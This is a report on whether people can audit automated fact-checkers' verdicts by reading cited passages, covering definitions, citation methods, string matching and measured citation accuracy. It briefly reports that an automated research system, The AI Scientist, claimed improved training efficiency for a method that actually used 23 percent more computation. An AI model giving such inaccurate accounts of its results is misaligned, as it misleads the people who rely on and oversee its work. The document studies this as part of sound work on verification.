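# Can people check an automated fact-checker by reading the passages it cites?

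## What it means for a verdict to be auditable

An automated fact-checker, or checker for short, is a program that compares a text with a source, which may be one document or several. Many checkers use a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to interpret and write language. The checker splits the text into claims, which are single statements, and gives each one a verdict. The verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "unsupported", and "unsupported" means that the source doesn't settle the claim. Often the checker also cites a span, an exact stretch of the source, as grounds for the verdict. Because checkers make mistakes, a person, the reviewer, may have to decide whether to accept a verdict.

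A verdict is auditable if a reviewer can judge, with acceptable effort, whether it is correct from the grounds displayed with it. Traceability is a weaker requirement, met if someone can find and open the recorded grounds for a verdict, however poor they are. Auditability also depends on who the reviewer is and how much time they have, so the same display can make a verdict auditable for one reviewer but not another. Because the purpose of review is to catch mistakes, the definition includes wrong verdicts, which are auditable if the displayed passages let the reviewer see the mistake.

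*AuditMAI* (2024), a proposal for continuously auditing AI systems, defines auditability more broadly, as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material that answers concrete audit questions. These questions may concern the fairness or performance of an entire system. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) use a sense closer to the one needed here in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, which covers AI agents that search the literature and draft research reports. They call an agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only the output, the cited sources and a structured record that links the two. This test needs changing for a fact-checker, because a machine produces a verdict in seconds. It makes more sense to compare the time a reviewer takes to check the verdict with the time they would need to judge the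 claim by reading the source unaided.

Auditability differs from accuracy, which is the share of a checker's verdicts that are right. A very accurate checker may return only labels, which leaves no way to tell which ones are wrong. Auditability also differs from transparency, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision process and context of use. The paper treats transparency as contributing to auditability. A reviewer who had the checker's weights and training data would still not know whether a trial report gives the figure in a claim. For an audit, the cited passage need not have played any part in producing the verdict, since a passage found afterwards may settle the claim just as well. Persuasiveness is the property most easily mistaken for auditability. A persuasive display makes readers more likely to accept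 any verdict, right or wrong, while an auditable one makes them more likely to accept right verdicts and reject wrong ones.

### Six conditions

The definition breaks down into conditions, each of which matters only once the ones above it hold:

1. The citation opens, at the right place, in a document the reviewer can access.
2. The quoted words stand in the source.
3. They bear on this claim, and not merely on its topic.
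4. They are sufficient evidence: a careful person who reads them reaches the verdict that the whole source warrants.
5. The reviewer can judge them in reasonable time, with the knowledge that reviewer has.
6. Wrong verdicts look different from right ones.

A program can test whether a link opens and whether the quoted text appears in the source. Any further check needs judgement from a person or another fallible model.

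Genuine quotation matters when a system cites its own notes, because the notes can misstate the source. *ProReviewer* (2026), which uses a language model to review scientific manuscripts, records evidence in a log and links each point of its review to log entries. Two human reviewers audited 120 review points from 30 papers. The cited entries supported 98.3 percent of the points, but only 87.2 percent of the 172 entries matched the manuscript, and 84.2 percent of the points passed both tests. Some entries gave a number from the wrong row or column of a table. A reader who checked only the log would have missed these errors. Exact quotation prevents misstatements of running text but helps less with tables, where a quotation can give a correct number and leave out its heading.

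Rasheed and colleagues turn similar requirements into measures. Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source. Coverage can reach 100 percent even if every cited passage is irrelevant, so they also insist on provenance soundness, the share of claim–source pairs in which the source entails the claim strongly enough to pass a set threshold. Their other two measures are the share of real conflicts between sources that the system reports, and audit effort, the mean number of minutes a domain expert needs per claim. Their proxy for audit effort is weaker because it counts the steps and sources in a claim's path, and so gives one line of jargon the same score as one plain sentence.

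How much time is reasonable for an audit is a choice, and the results depend on it. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) reports that 7.2 percent of claim records from its own research system could not be verified within a fixed audit budget, against 41.8 to 58.6 percent for the systems it compared. When people then reviewed 20 selected records and could fetch more evidence, they kept 14 of the automated labels. Some of the changes came from evidence missing from the original bundle, and others from reading the same evidence differently.

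Nobody can test the last condition on a single verdict, because it concerns the whole run of a checker's output. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call the corresponding property error verifiability and measure it for the justifications that language models write for their answers. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right or wrong and whether a rater judged it correctly without the justification. In each group they take the share of answers that a rater judges correctly with the justification in view. Their score is the plain average:

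v_bal = ¼ (v_right,easy + v_right,hard + v_wrong,easy + v_wrong,hard)

where "easy" marks the answers judged correctly without help. Someone who approves everything gets 1 in both groups of right answers and 0 in both groups of wrong ones, hence 0.5, the level of chance. If the model is right nine times in ten, the same person has a plain accuracy of 90 percent, which is why plain accuracy is a poor measure of review.

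Across seven models and five sets of questions, with language models as raters, the more accurate models tended to score lower on v_bal, with most of the drop on wrong answers. In a small study, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems and were right 83.6 percent of the time without the justifications and 80.9 percent with them. The justifications were model-written arguments, mostly about mathematics and general knowledge, so these numbers do not apply to quoted passages. The results do show that a system can become more accurate while its remaining errors get harder to spot.

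### Four displays of one claim

Suppose a summary of a drug trial contains the claim that 12 percent of patients on the drug had nausea, and the source is the trial report. In each row below, the checker's verdict is "supported", the link opens, and the quotations match the report word for word, so all four verdicts are traceable.

| Case | What the report establishes | What the checker cites |
|---|---|---|
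| Right verdict, irrelevant span | 24 of 200 patients on the drug had nausea | "Patients with chronic nausea were not eligible." |
| Wrong verdict, genuine span | 12 percent had nausea at the high dose, 8 percent across all doses | "Nausea occurred in 12 percent of patients." |
| Right verdict, span for experts | 24 of 200 patients on the drug had nausea | "PT nausea, TEAE, n (%): 24 (12.0)" |
| Right verdict, forty spans | 24 of 200 patients on the drug had nausea | Forty sentences that mention nausea |

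The sentence about eligibility is on topic but neither supports nor refutes the claim. A benchmark that scores labels would count the verdict as correct, but a careful reviewer has no basis for approving it and may well reject it. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), on automating governance reviews, makes the general point that a final decision and the record behind it can fail independently.

For the high-dose figure, the displayed evidence is insufficient. The quoted sentence is in the report and is about nausea, and the number matches. But the heading above the sentence limits it to the high-dose group, and without that heading, readers can't distinguish this wrong verdict from a right one. Showing the heading and the total would make the verdict auditable, though it would still be wrong.

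The coded table row settles the claim for anyone who knows that TEAE means treatment-emergent adverse event (an unwanted event that begins after treatment starts) and PT means preferred term (the standard name of a condition in a medical dictionary). *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), a paper on model explanations, says that verifiability depends on a method the intended audience accepts as adequate, and notes that a pharmacologist can verify evidence without simplifying it. On that view, a pharmacologist could audit the verdict but a press officer could not. Explaining the abbreviations or choosing a different reviewer would fix this.

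A reviewer who spends half a minute on each of forty cited spans needs twenty minutes, and searching the report for the word "nausea" might be quicker. If one table row settles the claim, the checker can cite that row and drop the rest. But if the report never states the total, the reviewer has to count individual case descriptions, and the claim will be slow to check however well the checker chooses its spans.

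### GauntletScore's audit record

Companies that sell checking systems tend to use "auditable" to mean what this report calls traceability. The most detailed recent case is *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026), a company preprint that describes a checker sold by Genstrata, the firm Hobbs and Hinson founded. A fast model first identifies the kind of claim and what needs checking. The engine then splits the claim into parts and asks models from different providers, which the company calls readers, about each part. It uses typed questions, which have a fixed set of answers. For the nausea claim, the engine might ask whether the report gives a nausea rate for all patients on the drug and, separately, whether that rate is 12 percent. An evidence ledger stores every answer with its reader, source and strength.

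A fixed rule turns the ledger into a verdict. It starts at even odds and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each answer, which is how much more probable the answer would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A cap on the ratio limits how far any one answer can move the result, and evidence that shares an origin counts only once. If the cap were 5 (an invented figure, because the company does not publish its thresholds), two independent favourable answers at the cap would move the odds from 1:1 to 25:1. Evidence against a claim faces a stricter test and counts only when two readers agree on it. A third, slower reader joins unless the first two both find the claim supported with high confidence, and a weighted vote settles any remaining disagreement.

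Hobbs and Hinson call a verdict "auditable" when someone can trace it to the readers' recorded answers and to the parts of the source it rests on. This gives a reviewer a record to open, but the definition doesn't establish whether the passages are sufficient, how long a reviewer needs with them, or whether the record of a wrong verdict looks any different from that of a right one. Much of the ledger also consists of models' answers. A stored "yes" to the question about 12 percent is another machine judgement that a reviewer has to check against the report.

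The ledger helps developers find which stage caused an error. Hobbs and Hinson traced each of the 29,320 verdicts in their benchmark run to the stage that decided it, and found that a rule comparing numbers in claim and source had wrongly rejected 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones. Developers could not do this with a single model that returns only a label. The evaluation did not test whether the ledger helps a reviewer check a single verdict. In ordinary use the engine produces an audit report with a short reason for each verdict, the sources consulted and the passage relied on, but the evaluation used none of these reports. AI agents read the samples of errors, and no person checked their reading. The public release contains only claim identifiers and labels, so outsiders can recompute the score but cannot inspect the grounds for any verdict. The company has begun a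 study that compares its verdicts with those of human evaluators, but this will measure agreement, not auditability. A test of auditability would give people a mixture of right and wrong verdicts, with and without the reports, and count the errors they catch.

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026), a preprint from the firm Aethis, presents the company's system for deciding eligibility under written rules. It calls every decision fully auditable because a chain leads from the outcome through a rule to a clause of legislation. It also concedes that when the language model omits a citation or gives an invalid one, a fallback chooses a clause by similarity of meaning and may pick a closely related but incorrect one. A reader would then find a complete chain and a genuine quotation, but from the wrong clause. *Data Journalist Agent* (2026), on a system that writes data-driven articles,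 is more careful. It states that its auditability score measures whether a claim carries a verifiable trail, and that factual correctness is a separate matter.

### The argument from verification

Why insist that the reviewer be able to judge correctness, when a record of the machine's reasons might seem valuable enough? The best-known answer is that of Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*. They consider a setting in which an AI system recommends an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. Their argument, laid out as premises, runs as follows:

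1. The goal is complementary performance, in which person and machine together do better than either does alone.
2. A person who always accepts the machine's answer does exactly as well as the machine, and one who always ignores it does as well as an unaided person. To do better than both, the person must be able to tell good recommendations from bad ones case by case.
3. An explanation helps with that only so far as it lets the person verify the answer more cheaply than by solving the problem afresh.
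4. Most explanations describe how the machine arrived at its answer, which usually does not settle whether the answer is right.
5. So most explanations do not produce complementary performance, and the exceptions should be those that permit verification.

If a machine only says that a maze has a path to the exit, a person must trust it or solve the maze. If the machine draws the path, the person can check whether it crosses a wall. Checking the path is easy even if finding it was hard, as with the certificates that computer scientists use for difficult search problems. However, a drawn path that crosses a wall does not prove that the maze has no valid path. Similarly, an irrelevant cited passage does not prove that a claim is unsupported.

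Fok and Weld support the fourth premise by pointing out that a machine may be wrong for a credible reason or right for a bad one, so a description of its reasons can mislead. The high-dose figure and the eligibility sentence in the table above are fact-checking examples of these two cases. Fok and Weld support their conclusion with published experiments, listing 29 combinations of study and task. Five had explanations that permitted verification, and all five achieved complementary performance. Three of the other 24 appeared to achieve it, but people in those studies did as well with only the recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations permitted verification, after the outcomes had been published, and most of the favourable cases are puzzles or question answering.

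Quoted passages do rather well by this standard. One of Fok and Weld's examples of an explanation that works is a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia giving Einstein's birthplace. In their contrasting example, the machine highlights the praise in a film review but misses the damning conclusion. A claim about a single number is similar to the birthplace example. Fok and Weld also describe a harder problem, a maze with three exits where the task is to find the nearest one. A path to one exit doesn't show which is nearest, and they expect that only the shortest paths to all three would help. A claim that nausea was the most common side effect is similar to this maze, because a reviewer also needs the rates of the other side effects.

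### Objections

Fok and Weld's argument about individual decisions applies to a reviewer who accepts or rejects a single verdict, because that is exactly the kind of decision they define. They leave aside auditing and debugging, for which they think explanations may be better suited, but by these they mean examining a model as a whole.

Spotting an error does not correct it. Fok and Weld illustrate this with a machine that is right 10 percent of the time and explains its answers so well that people always know when it is right. Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent with its help, and someone who is 50 percent accurate alone reaches 55 percent. Their results differ because each must solve the rejected cases alone. An auditable verdict thus protects people from accepting a wrong verdict, but they still have to find the correct one, usually by reading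 the source.

Auditability matters even when a checker is very accurate. GauntletScore's first two readers agreed with high confidence on 5,911 benchmark claims, and the verdict was right on all but 74 of them. Hobbs and Hinson could count those errors only because people had already labelled the claims, which nobody has done for a new document.

The strongest objection is that a record has value even if no reviewer ever reads it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommends audit trails for outside auditors, regulators and accident analysis. If the wrong nausea figure reaches patients, an investigator can use the stored span to find the sentence the checker relied on, correct the summary and look for other claims that went wrong in the same way. This is a good reason to demand traceability everywhere, but it does not make the original verdict auditable, because the correction comes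 after someone has approved the error and only if something prompts an investigation. Even a complete record can be hard to use. Rasheed and colleagues describe The AI Scientist, an automated research system that claimed improved training efficiency for a method that had used 23 percent more computation. The logs contained everything that had run, yet outside evaluators spent hours working out how the claim had come about.

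## How a checker links a claim to a passage, and how often the link is right

A checker can link a claim to a passage by giving the number of a source sentence, by copying a quotation as it writes, or by searching the source after it finishes writing. Each method has its typical failures. Some produce a broken or missing citation, which a program can catch. In others, the checker cites a real source sentence that doesn't settle the claim, and these errors reach the reviewer.

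### Numbered sentences

*GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that checks a summary against its source document. The tool splits the document into sentences labelled SENT0, SENT1 and so on, and gives them to a language model, followed by the summary up to and including the claim being checked. The earlier summary sentences help the model work out who "he" or "his" refers to. The model returns the numbers of the document sentences that bear on the claim, then a corrected version of the claim, and the tool highlights those sentences in the document.

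The model cites source sentences by number instead of copying them out, so it can't misquote them. It can still give a wrong number or too few numbers, and a program won't detect this, since any number within range leads to a real sentence. One of the tool's own training examples cites too few sentences. The claim dates an actor's film, *Blue Story*, to 2018. The reference answer removes the date and cites only a sentence that places the film "in the same year". The sentence before it gives the year, 2019. A reviewer who sees only the cited sentence can't tell that 2018 is wrong, so a display of cited sentences should include the neighbouring ones.

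### Precision, recall and F1

To score a checker's citations, researchers compare them with spans that human annotators have marked as evidence. Precision is the share of the cited spans that the annotators also marked. Recall is the share of the marked spans that the checker cited. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

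Suppose annotators mark three sentences of a trial report as evidence for or against the claim that 12 percent of patients on the drug had nausea. Sentence 41 limits the figures that follow to the high dose, sentence 42 gives 12 percent, and sentence 57 gives 8 percent across all doses. A checker cites sentences 42, 57, 60 and 61. Two of its four citations are marked sentences, so its precision is 0.5. It found two of the three marked sentences, so its recall is 0.67, and its F1 is 0.57.

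A higher F1 doesn't always mean better evidence. A checker that cites sentences 41 and 42 scores 0.8 without showing the reviewer the overall rate, while one that cites only sentence 57 scores 0.5 even though that sentence refutes the claim. FEVER, a benchmark of claims about Wikipedia articles, deals with this by listing alternative sets of sentences, each complete on its own. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) counts the evidence for such a claim as recovered if the passages include every sentence of at least one set. This comes closer to measuring whether the evidence is sufficient, but it doesn't penalize extra passages, so a checker could score well by citing forty.

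The model that Krishna and colleagues chose for their tool reached 86 percent precision and 81 percent recall on Wikipedia articles held back from training. GPT-4, with four worked examples in its prompt, reached 74 percent recall but only 39 percent precision. Human raters then checked the tool's citations for summaries of news articles, medical consultations and Reddit posts. They put precision at 95 percent and recall at 91 percent, and found the evidence sufficient for 86 percent of summary sentences (93 percent for news, 81 percent for consultations). The raters started from the sentences the tool had highlighted and added any that were missing, which may have made its choices look more complete than if the raters had selected evidence without seeing them. The model was much worse at finding errors than at finding evidence, and flagged only 40 percent of the wrong words in the summaries.

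### Citations written into the answer

Systems that answer questions often write their citations while writing the answer. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) studies this with FullCite, a framework in which a document identifier and a verbatim snippet follow every claim in the answer. The paper compares several ways of getting a model to produce this format.

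The simplest way to link a claim to a passage is to specify a citation format in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, models named a document without giving a snippet about 13 percent of the time, and their citation rate on yes/no questions was 36 percent. They also cited earlier documents more often, with the first two of the five supplied for each question receiving 82 percent of the citations.

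FullCite uses constrained decoding to enforce the format while the model writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. FullCite tracks whether the model is writing a claim, an identifier or a snippet, and within a snippet it allows only tokens that match the document's wording. Every finished snippet is therefore a real quotation, but it may not be relevant. If an attempt fails, the model starts again with more randomness, up to three times, and then returns a message that it cannot answer. On ASQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, 57 percent of attempts to answer ended with this message.

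A more lenient method lets the model misquote slightly and repairs the quotation afterwards. FullCite compares the model's snippet with the document it named and substitutes the closest passage if the two are similar enough. To measure similarity, it divides the number of distinct words the two share by the number of distinct words in both combined, and it requires a result of at least 0.7. Suppose the model writes "Nausea occurred in 12 percent of patients" where the document has 8 percent. The two sentences share six of eight distinct words, or 0.75, so the program replaces the invented quotation with the genuine one. The reviewer then sees a number that contradicts the claim, which is useful, but a program that only counts valid citations would record a success.

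### The right document and the wrong span

Yeginbergen and colleagues score the choice of document and the choice of span separately. Their results for two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, show how much the two scores can differ. ExpertQA is a set of questions from 32 professional and academic fields, and "repaired" refers to the method that corrects near-quotations.

| Model and questions | Document F1, prompted | Document F1, repaired | Span F1, prompted | Span F1, repaired |
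|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, BioASQ | 58.08 | 49.25 | 6.18 | 24.23 |
| Qwen, ExpertQA | 56.42 | 53.92 | 5.56 | 28.44 |
| Qwen, ASQA | 33.87 | 80.98 | 12.80 | 61.87 |
| Gemma, BioASQ | 36.57 | 43.37 | 28.84 | 20.90 |
| Gemma, ExpertQA | 42.15 | 44.18 | 16.01 | 30.13 |
| Gemma, ASQA | 18.16 | 53.17 | 12.42 | 41.80 |

With Qwen on BioASQ, the document score fell by about nine points while the span score almost quadrupled. Gemma's scores moved the other way on the same questions. In every row, the document score is higher than the span score for the same method. Qwen's prompted answers would often have pointed a reviewer to the right paper but the wrong passage, so the reviewer would still have had to search the paper.

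The repair can't explain the changes in document F1, because it works inside the document the model has already named. But the repaired runs also retried malformed answers and gave up after repeated failures, so they produced different answers to score. Two of the three question sets were easier than ordinary use in one respect, because Yeginbergen and colleagues removed about 500 examples from ExpertQA and 350 from ASQA whose documents did not state the evidence explicitly. Even with these examples removed, span scores on ExpertQA were low, though larger models may do better.

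### Searching after the text is written

A post-hoc system adds citations after the text is written. It splits the text and the source into sentences, ranks the source sentences by how well they match each claim, and cites the best match. It may rank them by counting shared words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. This works on any text, whether a person or a model wrote it, but readers can't tell from a citation added afterwards what led a model to its answer.

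Matching by similarity typically fails by picking a sentence that resembles the claim but doesn't support it. For example, a sentence that gives the nausea rate as 8 percent closely matches a claim that gives it as 12 percent. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which studies misattributed numbers in papers written by AI research agents, finds embeddings poorly suited to labelled experimental results, because the labels for the mean and standard deviation of one measurement have nearly the same meaning and differ only in the exact token. In the FullCite experiments, a simple search method had the highest span F1 (75) on the general-knowledge questions, which had fewer than two documents per question, but scored only 17 on the biomedical questions.

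*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing sources while generating a response with adding citations afterward. It used four datasets and, almost entirely, one model of 8 billion parameters. On FEVER, the best generation-time method scored 94 percent for correctness and 27 percent for coverage, while the post-hoc method scored 75 and 74. The paper defines correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and coverage as the share of reference citations that appear in the response. Coverage can't be the recall used in that mean, despite the similar definition, because a harmonic mean of 94 percent requires a recall of at least 89 percent. Most likely, the generation-time method cited rarely and was usually right when it did. If so, a reviewer would have good evidence for a minority of claims and none for the rest. Two university library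 staff examined samples from all the datasets and found fabricated or out-of-collection citations in 41 percent of the generation-time responses and 37 percent of the post-hoc ones.

### What a string match guarantees

If a checker has to quote the source word for word, a program can search the source for the quotation and reject it if the words aren't there. This string match takes almost no computation. An exact match guarantees that the words are in the document and, unless they occur more than once, shows where.

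Strict matching also rejects accurate quotations because of a curly quotation mark or a line break, so most systems relax it. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests how well models back clinical claims with quotations from guidelines, accepts a quotation if it matches the source after standardizing capitalization, punctuation, spacing and table markup. It also accepts a quotation with an ellipsis if the fragments on either side appear in the source in the same order. It ignores fragments shorter than ten characters and requires at least two that are ten characters or longer.

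Each relaxation weakens the guarantee. In an invented example, the source reads "Nausea occurred in 12 percent of patients at the high dose and in 8 percent of all patients." The quotation "Nausea occurred in 12 percent … of all patients" passes the ellipsis test because both fragments appear in the source in that order, but it reports a rate that the source contradicts. A reviewer who sees only the quotation will miss the error, which is obvious in the full sentence.

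Approximate matching carries a similar risk. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether a scientific paper is new, aligns the tokens of a quotation with those of the source and accepts the quotation if a confidence score exceeds 0.6. The score depends partly on a similarity ratio, which is twice the number of matching tokens divided by the total in both texts. For the sentences that give 12 and 8 percent, the ratio is 12/14, or 0.86, so a loose threshold can let a changed number through. The safe course is to display the source's own wording after an approximate match. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), on checking citations in scholarly writing, does something similar by linking each sentence the model returns to a sentence in the source. It tries an exact match, then a match on part of the sentence, then a match on shared words. Fewer than 0.1 percent of sentences fail all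 three and are discarded. Nearly every returned sentence therefore has a counterpart in the source, but the failure rate doesn't measure how many support their claims.

A failed match doesn't prove a claim false either. *Beyond fabrication* tests a strict program that matches the numbers in a paper to the recorded results of its experiments. The program certified only about half of the claims that human annotators had traced. A language model doing the same job accepted 19 of 53 claims that the annotators had marked as untraceable. When the program and the model both accepted a claim, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases. The two checks make different mistakes, so their agreement is much stronger evidence than either verdict alone, but requiring it leaves many sound claims uncertified.

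### Rules that overrule the model

A genuine quotation can still contradict the verdict it accompanies. Pavlíček and colleagues built a checker with program rules meant to catch this. The model reads a claim with up to eight passages and returns a verdict. For each passage it also reports a stance (whether the passage supports or refutes the claim) and a confidence. The program then applies four rules, and replaces any verdict that fails one with "not enough information", the equivalent of unsupported:

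- A verdict of supported or refuted needs at least one passage with the matching stance at a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- A verdict of supported also needs the model to report that the evidence covers everything the claim asserts.
- If confident passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
- If the claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", a second model call checks that the cited passages establish who said what, and when.

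One test claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring the contributions of workers. The model received a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. It marked the sentence as refuting the claim and wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false, but gave "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage was marked as supporting the claim, the stance rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". This was still wrong, but probably less harmful than telling a reader that the source supports the claim.

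The rules did more harm than good. In the main run, which used one model of 9 billion parameters, they changed 24 of 293 verdicts. Ten went from right to wrong, five went from wrong to right, and nine were wrong before and after. The rule about reported speech caused seven of the ten changes from right to wrong. In one of these cases, it treated the noun "states" as a reporting verb in a claim about revenue going to Nigerian states. On the 100 real-world claims in the test, the number of correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65.

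The stance rule uses only the model's own labels, not the passages, so if the model misreads a passage and marks it as supporting, the verdict goes through. The rule's value therefore depends on how reliably the model labels passages, which varied widely. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical passages to ten models, the rules' net effect ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of 15. In 27 of the overturned verdicts, the model had given the claim one label while every passage it was confident about pointed to the other. The passages' label was right in 19 of these cases. A program could use that label instead, but it would be wrong in the other eight, so it is better to have a person check these contradictions.

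In this study, linking a claim to the right passages did not ensure a correct verdict. The main run used small collections of passages chosen to make the evidence easy to find, and the model received the complete reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The final verdict was wrong for 56 of those 226. Pavlíček and colleagues had used the same claims while developing the system, so the exact rates may not carry over to new material.

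### How often citations support their claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent measurement of research agents, which search the web and write reports with links. The study gave 130 research questions to 14 models. A program extracted each sentence with its citation, fetched the cited page and tested whether the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it.

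For each of the 11 commercial models, links worked at least 94 percent of the time and the pages were on topic at least 80 percent of the time. The cited pages supported the facts less often, from 39 percent of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4's links worked 100.0 percent of the time, but the pages supported the facts only 48 percent of the time. These models have since had successors, so the numbers describe the first half of 2026.

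Cited pages supported fewer of the models' claims when the models searched longer. Onweller and colleagues let two models make between 2 and 150 tool calls, such as searches, before writing. As the number of calls rose, the share of claims supported by the cited page fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of links that worked and the share of cited pages that were on topic both stayed above 92 percent. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models confuse facts from different pages as they read more of them. A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages would not notice the decline.

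Some of the measured failures may be due to the method. The judging model failed a citation if the page contradicted the fact, if the page did not contain it, or if the judgement was uncertain. The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, although the agent may have meant it only for the last sentence. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judging model by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions. The citations were to whole web pages and came from systems that write reports, so the results do not directly measure how well a fact-checker cites passages for its verdicts.

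### How well models grade citations

Because a language model did the grading, it matters how well such models grade. A team from the same firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers, tested this in July 2026 in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). The team took one long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60 percent of its cited claims. One altered claim said the Taylor series is a finite sum but cited a calculus textbook that defines it as infinite. Eight models judged each of the report's 624 pairs of claim and citation for relevance and for factual support, making 1,248 decisions per model.

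To make the reference labels, a council of six language models first judged each case. All six agreed on 870 decisions, which a human reviewer then confirmed, and the reviewer settled the other 378 individually. Two of the eight models under test were also in the council, which may have helped them on the unanimous cases, because the reviewer saw the agreed answer before judging. About 40 percent of the claims contained no planted error, but only 18.4 percent of the pairs passed on factual support, so many of the claims without planted errors probably had poor citations too.

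So few of the citations are good that a model that rejected all of them would be right 81.6 percent of the time. Leung and colleagues therefore report F1, which combines precision (the share of citations the model accepts that are good) and recall (the share of good citations that the model accepts). The eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on factual support, with overlapping margins of error. On relevance they scored between 0.70 and 0.91, and GPT-5-mini, one of the cheapest, scored highest.

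The models caught most of the planted errors, from about 86 percent of the subtlest to nearly all of the reversed statements. Their main mistake was rejecting citations that supported the claim, at rates between 18 and 47 percent. If the judging model in *Cited but Not Verified* had the same tendency, the true share of supported facts would be higher than reported. For example, a judge that rejects 30 percent of good citations and accepts no bad ones would report 49 percent when the true figure is 70. We can't use these error rates to correct the reported range of 39 to 77 percent, because they come from one report full of planted errors, but they are a reason not to treat that range as exact.

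On the 378 cases that divided the council, each model on it matched the human label on factual support between 43 and 67 percent of the time. Partial support is one likely source of disagreement. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, tested seven older automatic measures on 12,681 pairs of statement and citation that people had graded. The human graders found full support in 52 percent of the pairs, partial support in 11 percent and none in 36 percent. The best measures separated full support from none fairly well but were less reliable on partial support. One partly supported statement said that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia and lies off the coast of Tasmania, but the cited page confirmed only the first claim. A grader that can only pass or fail the citation misdescribes it either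 way. A checker that first splits the statement into two claims can mark the first as supported and the second as unsupported, and cite the page only for the first.

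## What a quoted passage can and cannot prove

A quotation can prove that a source contains a statement, but not that the source lacks one. A single passage can be enough to back up a verdict of "supported", which means that some passage in the source establishes the claim, or "contradicted", which means that some passage establishes something incompatible with it. "Unsupported" means that no passage settles the claim in either direction. Quoting one passage can't prove this, because the verdict depends on every passage in the source.

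### The three verdicts in the nausea example

Suppose again that the claim is that 12 percent of patients on the drug had nausea, and a table row in the trial report gives nausea in 24 of those 200 patients. The reviewer can divide 24 by 200, get 12 percent, and approve "supported" without reading the other pages, provided that nothing elsewhere in the report qualifies the row. But a footnote might explain that the count leaves out patients who stopped treatment early, or a correction at the end might change 24 to 34. The row can't rule this out, because confirming that there is no qualification also requires checking the whole source. Qualifications tend to appear in predictable places, such as headings, footnotes, definitions and correction notices, so a checker can show these along with the row.

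If the row gives 16 of 200 instead, the rate is 8 percent, which contradicts the claim if both are about the same thing. The reviewer has to make sure they are. Sixteen patients could have had nausea in the first month and 24 by the end of the trial, or 16 could have had severe nausea and 24 nausea of any kind.

Suppose the report never gives a nausea rate for patients on the drug, so the correct verdict is "unsupported". The checker might cite the sentence "Nausea was among the most frequent side effects." That sentence doesn't give the rate, but it doesn't show that the rest of the report omits it either. Ten more sentences like it wouldn't show that. To confirm the verdict, the reviewer has to read the whole report or trust someone else's search of it.

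An exception is when a source describes its own coverage. The sentence "We did not record side effects separately for each treatment group" would be good evidence that the report can't support the claim. A statement that a list is complete can even change the verdict. If a table lists every side effect that affected at least 5 percent of patients on the drug, and nausea isn't in it, then fewer than 5 percent of those patients had nausea and the table contradicts the claim.

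### How a genuine quotation falls short

A string match can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but the quotation may still not support the claim. The invented examples below show five ways this happens.

| Shortfall | Quotation | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim overstates the quotation | "The drug may cause nausea." | The drug causes nausea. |
| The claim adds a point | "Of 200 patients on the drug, 24 had nausea." | 12 percent of patients on the drug had nausea, mostly in the first week. |
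| The claim drops a condition | "At the high dose, 12 percent of patients had nausea." | 12 percent of patients on the drug had nausea. |
| The claim combines several passages | "On the drug, 12 percent of patients had nausea." | Nausea was twice as common on the drug as on placebo. |
| The quotation is about something else | "Nausea occurred in 12 percent of patients." (The sentence describes an earlier trial of another drug.) | 12 percent of patients on the drug had nausea. |

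A reviewer can detect most of these errors by comparing the claim with the quotation. For example, the claim may omit the word "may" or add a mention of the first week. The sentence about the earlier trial is harder to catch because its wording fits the claim, and only the surrounding text reveals the error. A dropped condition is also hard to catch if it appears in a heading above the quoted sentence, as with the high-dose figure discussed earlier. Reading the quotation more closely won't help in these cases, so the display has to include the heading, the table title or the name of the study.

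A claim that combines passages needs a quotation for each part, and the parts have to fit together. If the placebo rate of 6 percent covers one month and the drug's 12 percent covers six months, both quotations are genuine but they don't support the comparison. Experiments described later show that reviewers also do worse on answers that combine passages.

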